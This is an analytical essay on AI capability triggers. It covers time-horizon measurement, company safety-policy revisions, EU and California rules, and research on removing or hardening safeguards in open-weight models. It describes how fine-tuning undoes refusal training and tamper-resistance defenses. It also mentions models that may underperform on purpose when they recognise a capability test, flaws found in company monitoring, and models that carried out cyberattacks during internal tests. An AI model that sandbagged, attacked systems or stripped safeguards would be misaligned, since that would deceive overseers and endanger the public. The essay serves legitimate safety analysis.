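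The difficulty of multiplying the time horizon by a given factor also depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a tenfold margin gives less protection at the bottom of the scale than higher up.

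Testing more often allows a smaller margin, but METR needs at least one to two weeks for an evaluation and skips some releases because its capacity is limited. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights eleven days after launch, so even a test that began at launch might not have finished before the weights were public.

For open weights, the margin has to last as long as people use the model, because the restriction can't be restored after a later test. The doubling times above are a poor guide to how large the margin should be, because they describe a succession of new models, and the performance of a fixed set of weights presumably improves more slowly. None of these studies followed one model for several years as tools improved, so a regulator would have to guess the size of the margin.

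### When a test runs out of hard tasks

All of this assumes that the test can still measure the best models. A test is saturated when models solve nearly all its tasks. Without enough failures, the curve used to find a time horizon can't show whether a model is slightly or far above the trigger. Cotra gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. At a doubling time of 4.2 months, which AISI derives from METR's software results, that range covers 15 months of progress. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it said that the new set still had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do (METR, 2026). It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

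AISI has the same problem with hacking. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview solved all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt. It did so under a limit of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI keeps so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The low limit makes sense for tracking a trend, but not for a trigger, which should reflect the most an attacker could get out of the model.

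Adding longer tasks takes more and more expert time. If horizons double every 4.7 months, they grow almost sixfold in a year, so a test with 12-hour tasks would need 70-hour tasks a year later to stay equally hard. Timing one expert on one such task would take nearly two working weeks.

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR's update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff did not find any of the designs useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models still have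 room to improve on tasks like these, but a computer can't simply check the answers. If a restriction depends on the result, developers will have more grounds to dispute a score that comes from human judgment.

For hacking, AISI also uses simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. These tests may not stay useful for long either. An early version of Mythos Preview could not complete the harder of AISI's two networks, but a later version completed it in three of ten attempts. A developer that keeps training a model after it has been tested therefore needs to test it again, even if the name stays the same. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* finds that standard hacking challenges may be close to saturation and recommends tests in which defenders fight back.

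According to METR's *Notes*, recent models are also increasingly able to distinguish capability tests from behavior tests. A model that recognizes a capability test could in principle do badly on it deliberately, in which case a low score would not show that it lacks the capability.

When a test can no longer show that a model is below the trigger, a developer can apply the safeguards. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.3 Codex, which it treated as High in cybersecurity without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

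## The record of capability triggers in company safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have public safety policies that contain capability triggers, and each has reached a trigger or an early warning since the spring of 2025. The companies usually had safeguards ready when a model came close to a threshold. OpenAI put safeguards on GPT-5.3 Codex without proof that the model was dangerous, as Anthropic had done with one of its own models the year before. Anthropic, whose record is the best documented, also changed its policy several times when a model was close to a threshold.

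### From a named capability to a safeguard

The three policies follow roughly the same sequence. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving people with basic technical training substantial help in making a biological weapon. It then tests its strongest models for that capability. If it decides the results don't rule the capability out, it must put certain safeguards in place before release.

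Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which dates from September 2023, grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 adds stronger protection against theft of the weights and stronger filters to stop the model from helping with weapons. Under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic could release a model with only ASL-2 safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Otherwise, including when the result was uncertain, the model needed ASL-3 safeguards and a further test to confirm that these were enough. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organization GovAI, the first version also committed Anthropic to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

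OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two capability levels, High and Critical. A model at High needs safeguards before release, and one at Critical also needs them during development. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one. A model that reaches the alert threshold might reach the critical level before the next round of tests, so the company should start preparing.

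### When to test again

The companies' first policies also set intervals for repeating the tests. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new tests whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Anthropic's 2023 policy required tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

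If each year training compute grows 5 times and methods become 3 to 10 times as efficient, effective compute grows 15 to 50 times a year. At that rate, it doubles in two to three months, quadruples in four to six months, and grows sixfold in five and a half to eight months.

Anthropic had trouble keeping to its safety policy even in the first year. In October 2024, it admitted in the policy's changelog (Anthropic, 2026) that it had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The policy also called for a safety buffer covering a sixfold rise in effective compute, but in one field Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish that buffer, because it could not confidently predict that far ahead with its techniques.

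Anthropic responded by extending the interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed elicitation. This is reasonable, because a careful test every six months may be more useful than a careless one every three. But a longer interval also lets models improve more between tests. The AI Security Institute's early 2026 estimate implies that time horizons for hacking grow 2.4-fold in six months, compared with 1.6-fold in three.

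The other numerical rules lasted no longer, and companies now use their own judgment for most of the decisions they once based on effective compute. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version sets no fixed testing interval, but lets the company test more often or lower an alert threshold if progress outpaces its safety buffer. OpenAI's April 2025 version applies to new or updated products that could plausibly reach a threshold its existing safeguards don't cover. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

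### Triggers and near misses since May 2025

The main public decisions up to early December 2026 are:

| Date | Developer and model | Capability | Basis for the decision | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 22, 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Could not rule it out | ASL-3 safeguards, on the day of release |
| June and August 2025 | Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think | Help with hacking (Pro) and with weapons (Deep Think) | Alert threshold reached, dangerous level not declared | Faster work on safeguards for hacking |
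| July 17, 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Help for novices in making known biological threats | Precaution, without definitive evidence | High safeguards, on the day of release |
| February 5, 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3 Codex | Hacking | Precaution, without definitive evidence | High safeguards, on the day of release |
| February 10, 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 | Doing the work of an entry-level AI researcher | Judged below the threshold, but hard to rule out | Public report on sabotage risk, the same day |
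| November 10, 2026 | Anthropic, no single model | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Forecast from the rate of progress | Pause in releases announced November 30, as a voluntary step |

No company said in any of these cases that it had proof that a model already had the dangerous capability. Anthropic's evidence on Opus 4 included a trial in which people drew up plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with the model's help scored 63%, compared with 25% for those with only the internet. The difference was too large for the company to dismiss, but it didn't show that a novice could carry out such a plan.

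The announcements don't give the date of the decisive test, so outsiders can't measure the time from test to safeguard. They can check whether safeguards were in place at release, and for Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3 Codex they were. The companies managed this by starting early. Anthropic published its plans for ASL-3 in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The plans included extra vetting for some users, filters that screen requests and answers in real time, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for closing newly found loopholes. OpenAI warned in June 2025, a month before ChatGPT agent, that its coming models would probably reach High in biology, and it gave a similar warning about hacking two months before GPT-5.3 Codex.

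Later evidence supports Anthropic's decision to start its biology safeguards before it had proof they were needed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a reply to critics that the company had since seen concerning results in trials of its models' help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use the models for bioweapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*).

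A safeguard that starts on time may not keep working. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its filters. It then raised its past estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, according to a commentary for security professionals, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A trigger also helps only with capabilities named in advance. The report that the commentary discusses assesses four areas: misalignment, automated research, known chemical or biological weapons, and novel ones. Hacking is not among them, yet Anthropic's best-known restriction of the year, withholding Claude Mythos Preview from general release, was a response to the model's skill at hacking.

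### A threshold that no test can settle

Anthropic's trigger for AI research has been much harder to apply than the one for weapons. The current threshold is reached when AI's contribution doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Judging this requires researchers to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI, which they can't determine by testing a model.

Anthropic became less confident in its threshold judgments over 2026. In February it said that ruling out its earlier threshold, automating an entry-level researcher's work, was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgment than it liked. In August it judged that the pace had not doubled, but SiliconANGLE reports that it was less sure than before. By then, its best tests on research tasks no longer had problems that were hard for its models.

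On November 2, Anthropic told prospective investors that it might meet the threshold imminently. It also admitted that it had previously noticed such an acceleration only afterwards, according to Ghosts in the Machine's *Anthropic* (2026), a news briefing. The version of the investor document filed a week earlier had contained no such warning. On November 9 the company judged that its new model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this judgment uncertain. The next day it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

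By Anthropic's account, the trigger took effect slightly early, but METR thinks it may have been late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If they had, Anthropic took almost four months to recognize it.

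Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive access to private data, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. That concern is real, since rivals would value details of how a company speeds up its research. But the redactions also mean that the public has to take the most important trigger decision of 2026 largely on trust.

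### Changes to the thresholds

Anthropic has changed its policy more often than it has activated new safeguards under it. The direction of each change below is a judgment from the company's own descriptions:

| Version and date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 15, 2024 | Extends the three-month test interval to six months | Looser |
| 2.1, March 31, 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold in two and adds one for help to state weapons programs | More detailed |
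| 2.2, May 14, 2025 | Drops sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security has to stop | Looser |
| 3.0, February 24, 2026 | Drops the unilateral commitment to pause, adds Risk Reports and dated safety goals | Looser on stopping, tighter on disclosure |
| 3.1, April 2, 2026 | Defines the AI research threshold as doubled progress, not doubled productivity | Higher bar than the other reading |
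| 3.2, April 29, 2026 | Lets the trust that helps govern the company request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Tighter |
| 3.3, May 26, 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Redefined |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2.

The timing of some changes looks bad. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it first activated ASL-3. A footnote had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, and the revision excluded sophisticated insiders more generally. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but employees with legitimate access may be among the likelier people to steal a model's weights. The full rewrite came two weeks after Anthropic said it was struggling to rule out the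 research threshold.

The April change matters more than Anthropic suggested when it said it was clarifying wording that readers had found ambiguous, without significantly altering the policy. Doubling researchers' productivity is a lower bar than doubling the pace of progress, because progress also depends on the supply of chips. In July, Thomas Kwa of METR argued from Anthropic's own figures that coding agents alone had plausibly more than doubled its individual researchers' productivity. The company's staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. If Kwa is right, Anthropic would have met the threshold by July under the reading it had ruled out in April. It did not declare the threshold met until November.

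Anthropic generally defends the rewrite on grounds of flexibility. Its chief executive, Amodei, made that argument against Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate who had objected that version 3 abandons unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when the company can't show that the risk is acceptable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei adds that a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, and calls a general pause both infeasible and undesirable. On this view, a company that stopped alone would lose its influence without slowing the field much. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) accordingly includes a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

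Critics think Anthropic removes its limits when keeping them starts to become a disadvantage. The Center for AI Safety published a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking the day before the company sold shares to the public in November, and the statement has gathered more than 1,000 signatures, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*.

The goals that partly replaced the old commitments have produced some results. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company planned to develop an internal method of finding ways around its weapons filters that would do at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward program combined. It finished the method in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule. But unlike a trigger, a missed target date doesn't stop a release.

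The other companies have also revised their policies, loosening some parts and tightening others. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate danger. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements, after publicly acknowledging the change, if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind added a capability level for harmful manipulation in September 2025.

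Overall, the changes at Anthropic weakened the company's obligations when it reaches a threshold but required it to disclose more. Some revision was unavoidable, because the first policies set thresholds for capabilities that nobody yet knew how to measure. The weapons trigger also shows that a company can keep a burdensome commitment when it comes due. But outsiders can't plan around a threshold with much confidence if a company can redefine it shortly before reaching it.

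### Limited capability or working safeguards

A low risk rating can mean that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would prevent one. A rating based on weakness is less likely to last, since the next model will probably be stronger.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions, meaning those contrary to what the developer and users intend, at "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating from "very low" to "low", after three of its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case in eight claims, the first being that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong capabilities. Other claims include that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers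 would probably prevent most of the harm.

In October, METR published its review of that argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

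The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the conclusions stayed the same. Other work by METR suggests caution about the monitoring. According to METR's *Updates*, in early 2026 a staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar exercise at OpenAI in the autumn also found vulnerabilities.

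A low rating based on limited capability becomes outdated as models improve. The reviewed report covered models up to July 15, and Anthropic published its assessment of Mythos 5.2 on November 9. If time horizons on software tasks double every 4.2 months, they would have almost doubled between those dates. Anthropic already assumes that its strongest models could help with biological weapons, so a low rating for that risk has to depend on the filters instead.

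METR had been harsher about an earlier report, from February, in which Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, concluded that the report did not adequately support this rating. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks the problem goes beyond Anthropic. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control, and companies don't make standardized claims that an auditor could check. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it promised, but that doesn't show that the tests would have revealed the danger.

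### What the EU Code and SB 53 require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a legal capability trigger. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognized way to show that they comply with the AI Act, and all three companies have signed. Signatories must define tiers of serious risk in measurable terms, including at least one tier that their models haven't reached, and estimate when they will reach it. They must also leave a safety margin for capabilities that improve after a test. If they judge the risk unacceptable, they must take measures such as holding the model back or withdrawing it. They must generally update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, which restores something like Anthropic's 2024 interval.

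California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds and the safeguards attached to them, and justify any material change within 30 days. It must also send the state summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Triggers tied to release can miss that risk. When the August report came out, for example, Anthropic's staff were already making heavy use of an unreleased model stronger than Mythos 5. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

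The penalty makes a company's promises enforceable, but it also gives the company a reason to promise less. Calvin complained that Anthropic was the first company to write a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its RSP, one that had no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei again cited the need for flexibility. The developer chooses the threshold under both the Code and SB 53, but the Code gives European officials more to question because signatories have to justify their tiers to the EU's AI Office.

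### How far one company's trigger reaches

A trigger can ensure that a safeguard is ready when a dangerous capability is first released. The benefit depends on how soon other developers catch up. Open-weight models are estimated to lag by four to seven months in hacking, so a safeguard that starts on release day can restrict access for at most that long. If it starts two months late, two to five months remain. A four-month delay, which METR's findings suggest for the research threshold, would leave at most three months.

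Anthropic's policy does not directly slow down OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Moonshot. A trigger can affect them indirectly if they copy the safeguard or a law later requires it. GovAI notes that company policies served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules. But that influence takes years, and a rival may need only a few months to match the model that met the trigger.

Capability triggers did not directly cause the slowdowns of late 2026 either. According to Cotra, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning after models misbehaved. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep pace (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Amodei presented the company's actions as voluntary first steps toward a law that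 would require risk assessments, outside testing and limits on the speed of development. Until such a law binds the other developers, they can release an equally capable model during Anthropic's pause, with weaker safeguards or as open weights.

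## Attack experiments: safeguards trained into open-weight models

A model with published weights has only the safeguards its developer built into them. To find out how long these last, researchers modify a protected model as an attacker might, then test what it does. When developers add a safeguard at the end of training, outside testers have usually undone it within several hundred steps of further training. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work much better, but only for some kinds of knowledge, and only until someone supplies the missing information.

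### Why refusal training is easy to undo

Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests near the end of training. By then the model has learned biology, chemistry and programming from trillions of tokens of text. Refusal training changes how it responds without removing much of what it has learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) quote an earlier description of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around capabilities that are still there. An attacker can therefore recover these capabilities by undoing the refusal training, without teaching the model anything new.

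In each step of fine-tuning, the training software gives the model a small batch of examples, compares its outputs with the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly. A few dozen steps are often enough to undo a safeguard, according to a review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Even fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may accidentally make it less safe.

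Casper and colleagues report that users outside the laboratory have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight language models specifically to disable their safeguards, and that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

Once one person has removed a safeguard and uploaded the altered weights, everyone else only has to download them. A safeguard in open weights therefore delays the general public only until the fastest attacker willing to share has removed it. It may delay someone longer if they want a capability that nobody has shared.

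### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known attempt to make a safeguard survive fine-tuning is Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. The idea is to attack the model repeatedly during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working.

TAR starts with an ordinary safeguard. To suppress dangerous knowledge, the developer trains the model so that hazardous text produces random internal activity, while other text produces the same activity as before. This safeguard is easy to remove, so a second phase strengthens it over 750 rounds. In each round, the software makes temporary copies of the model and attacks them with 64 steps of fine-tuning. It measures how well the attacked copies handle hazardous text and calculates what change to the original weights would have made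 the copies worse at it. It also calculates what change would best preserve the original model's normal abilities, then applies a weighted sum of the two changes.

In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimize

λ_TR × E[L_TR(attack(θ))] + λ_retain × L_retain(θ)

Here attack(θ) denotes the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many attacks. L_TR is high when an attack has succeeded, and L_retain is high when the model has lost normal ability. The two λ values set the balance between resistance and usefulness. In their main experiments, Tamirisa and colleagues weighted resistance three or four times as heavily as usefulness. The problem has two levels because the attacker is also minimizing the model's loss on hazardous text, and the developer has to account for the result when choosing θ.

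An exact solution would require tracing how all 64 attack steps depend on the starting weights, which takes a great deal of computation. TAR instead calculates the correction at the attacked weights and applies it directly to the original ones, as if the attack had only added a fixed amount to them.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. When the researchers trained the model to make the attacker's loss as high as possible, it learned to disrupt the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker quickly recovered. Training for high entropy worked better. Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, so a model with high entropy on hazardous text is close to guessing at random. In their plots, the model trained this way eventually held off the simulated attacker for the whole run.

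They tested TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, with up to 26 attacks that mostly lasted 500 steps. To measure dangerous knowledge they used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about fairly harmless facts that experts in weapons-related fields would know. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The scores after the attacks are averages over all of them:

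| Subject | Unprotected model | Best rival safeguard, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 61.3% | 35.2% | 67.3% and 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 44.3% | 27.1% | 68.2% and 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 41.3% | 28.6% | 68.2% and 60.7% |

TAR resisted these attacks far better than competing methods, but it lowered the model's scores on other subjects by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a loss few developers who compete for users would accept. A second version of TAR, meant to protect refusals, gave little protection. After the attacks, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 63.9% of the time, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

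The abstract of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* originally claimed resistance to "thousands" of fine-tuning steps, but the version published in 2025 claims "hundreds". The revised paper cites a critical study of its method, TAR, and acknowledges discussions with five of the critics, so their results probably contributed to the change.

### How small changes overturned the claims

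That critical study, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), examined TAR and an earlier defense called RepNoise, mostly using attacks that each defense's designers had already tried.

In the simplest experiment, Qi and colleagues repeated three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, using the original code and changing only the random seed. In the originally reported results, two of these attacks failed completely and the third reached about 45% on the biology questions. Those results fell within the range of the new runs, but for all three attacks the most successful run scored above 60%, not far below the unprotected model. RepNoise also failed in some runs when the order of the training examples varied.

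A single test can therefore make a defense look much stronger than it is. If a safeguard holds in 70% of runs, one trial will probably show it working, but an attacker who tries five times has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) of succeeding at least once.

Attacks also became more reliable after changes almost as small, such as using a popular training library in place of the designers' own code, or slightly different settings. One early TAR model scored no better than chance in the original question format, but above 45% when the researchers put the questions in the model's normal chat format and read its whole answer, without changing the weights. That 45% is weaker evidence of biology knowledge than it looks, because O'Brien and colleagues later found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. The scores above 60% are harder to explain that way. A later TAR model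 no longer had the chat-format problem, but it became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

Fine-tuning TAR on harmless biology text, which its designers had wanted the model to retain, restored most of its score on the hazardous questions. For RepNoise, 100 harmless examples were enough to bring back much of the harmful behavior. The harmless text didn't contain the dangerous facts, so they must have been in the model all along.

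Qi and colleagues suspect that TAR works by making the first steps of an attack unstable, so the weights change too much and the model breaks before it can relearn anything. When they kept those first steps stable, the attack consistently recovered most of the knowledge. This looks like a milder form of the problem TAR's designers saw with their first choice of loss function.

They also objected to averaging over attacks. In the version they examined, TAR's biology safeguard had been tested against 28 attacks, but 20 of them used the same method on the same data with different settings. Only two used a common form of fine-tuning that needs less computing power and that broke the safeguard, as TAR's designers had reported. If two attacks raise the score to 65% and the other 26 leave it at 25%, the average is 28%, which looks like near-perfect protection even though an attacker would use one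 of the two that work.

Qi and colleagues want developers to be as specific about which attacks a safeguard resists as manufacturers of safes are. A TL-15 rating, for example, certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. Qi and colleagues allow that a weak defense may still make an attack harder, or protect against accidental damage by ordinary users.

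Other defenses besides TAR also show a gap between claimed and confirmed resistance. According to Casper and colleagues, designers of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best result that outside testers have confirmed is several hundred steps. Part of the gap comes from the difference in units, since each step uses a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples make only 625 steps. The rest comes from stronger attacks. A defense that survives several rounds of fine-tuning usually seriously damages the model's general knowledge and fluency.

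### Leaving dangerous material out of training

If a developer never trains a model on certain facts, an attacker must teach the model those facts from scratch instead of recovering hidden knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion weights each on 550 billion tokens, varying only which texts they left out. By the usual formula of 6 × weights × tokens, each model took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP to train, roughly 1/440 of the EU's threshold.

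The filter works in two stages. A program first searches every document for terms taken from 24,453 papers related to biological threats. About 92% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and go straight into the training set. A small language model can then read the rest and decide which to remove. The strictest version skips this second stage and removes every document with two or more terms, over 8% of the total. In a milder version, the small model picked out harmless documents to keep for the last part of training. It needed 0.83% as much compute as training the main model. The complete filtering run took a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

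The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. They scored at chance level on biological-threat questions that did not show the possible answers together. When researchers fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats, the filtered models resisted for the full 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the best defenses applied after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data didn't bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking, one of those other defenses.

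An attacker can get around the filter by supplying the missing information in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions that were hard for non-experts but easy for anyone who had the right scientific abstract. When the prompt included the abstract, the filtered models answered about as well as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking helped because it disrupts a model's processing of hazardous text wherever the text comes from. But no combination of defenses withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

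How much this weakness matters depends on the attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document can also read it, so the model may add little. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that finding it is part of the difficulty. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model with a search tool would still be less useful to an attacker than an unfiltered one. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models, so the main practical question about filtering remains open.

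Filtering also seems to work best for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents, such as how a particular virus spreads. Researchers who filtered out toxic text had less success, and their models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs no special knowledge to be rude or to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behavior doesn't make it impossible. They also tried training models on false biology documents, but this failed and sometimes raised scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because the documents made the models more familiar with the subject.

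Filtering that works in one experiment may not work elsewhere. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI's filtering of biology texts was ineffective for gpt-oss, and they suspect that details of the method matter. Developers rarely publish what they removed, so it is hard to tell why one filter works and another doesn't. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were also weak for their size, could process only text, and had no training as chat assistants or agents. Their ability to answer biology questions is not a direct measure of their ability to help someone make a weapon.

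A determined attacker could also go well beyond 10,000 steps. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter took out about 42 billion tokens during the main stage of training. The test attack used less than 1% of that. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* estimates that the attack cost about $200. At the same price per token, fine-tuning on 42 billion tokens would cost about $28,000 and take 100 chips around two days. Most of those tokens would be harmless biology, so an attacker who could pick out the important documents would need far fewer.

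### Hacking material and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried something similar on a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing cyberattack material from its training before releasing it on October 23, 2026. The model scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without the removal and 33% for its predecessor, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and a month later the model led open-weight models on one independent index, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

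The removal doubled the model's failure rate on the test, from 9.5% to 19%, but this loss was small compared with the progress since the previous model. If the previous model was Kimi K3, which Moonshot had launched 99 days earlier, the score would have risen 57.5 points in that time without the removal. The 9.5 points lost therefore equal about 16 days of progress at the average pace. Measuring progress by the logarithm of the odds of success, which accounts for points being harder to gain near 100%, gives 27 days. By either measure, Moonshot gave up between two and four weeks of improvement, and anyone who downloaded the weights still got a much better hacking model than the previous one.

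Hacking is harder to filter out of training data than virology. A model that can find and repair software flaws has most of the skills it needs to exploit them, and Moonshot could hardly remove programming from the training data of a model it sells to programmers. Casper and colleagues had listed offensive and defensive security as a case where filtering might not be able to separate harmful uses from beneficial ones, and the 81% score is consistent with that concern. That score is for the model as Moonshot released it. Someone with examples of successful attacks could train the model further on them, and because it already has most of the underlying skills, the missing ones may be easier to restore than the biology in *Deep Ignorance*.

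### Standard tests in 2026

Designers of defenses used to choose their own attacks and measures, so their results were almost impossible to compare. In *TamperBench* (2026), Hossain, Tseng and colleagues ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. For each attack on each model, they searched for the best settings over 40 trials. This answers one of the main criticisms of earlier tests, that a defense may survive only because the attacker chose poor settings.

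Harmful answers were scored from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. An attack counted as successful only if the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general exam. Without that limit, an attacker could push Qwen3-8B toward full compliance, but its exam score fell from 59% to 18%, so the model may have been too damaged to help.

For each of the 21 models, at least one attack within this limit raised the harmfulness score above 0.74. Five of the models were protected versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. TAR lowered the worst harmfulness score by 0.12, but the model protected with it scored only about 0.18 on the exam before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the unprotected model. Part of the lower exam score came from failing to answer in the required format, and the rest from wrong answers.

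Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did much better when the researchers limited the attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% harmful examples, and tuned the defenses against it. Booster, for example, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. These methods may therefore protect a business that fine-tunes on data containing a few harmful examples, but they don't stop someone who is trying to remove the safeguard.

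Larger models were no safer in a first trial. The same kind of attack raised the benchmark score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with 8 billion weights. The benchmark covers only refusals and doesn't show how long filtered models would withstand equally thorough attackers.

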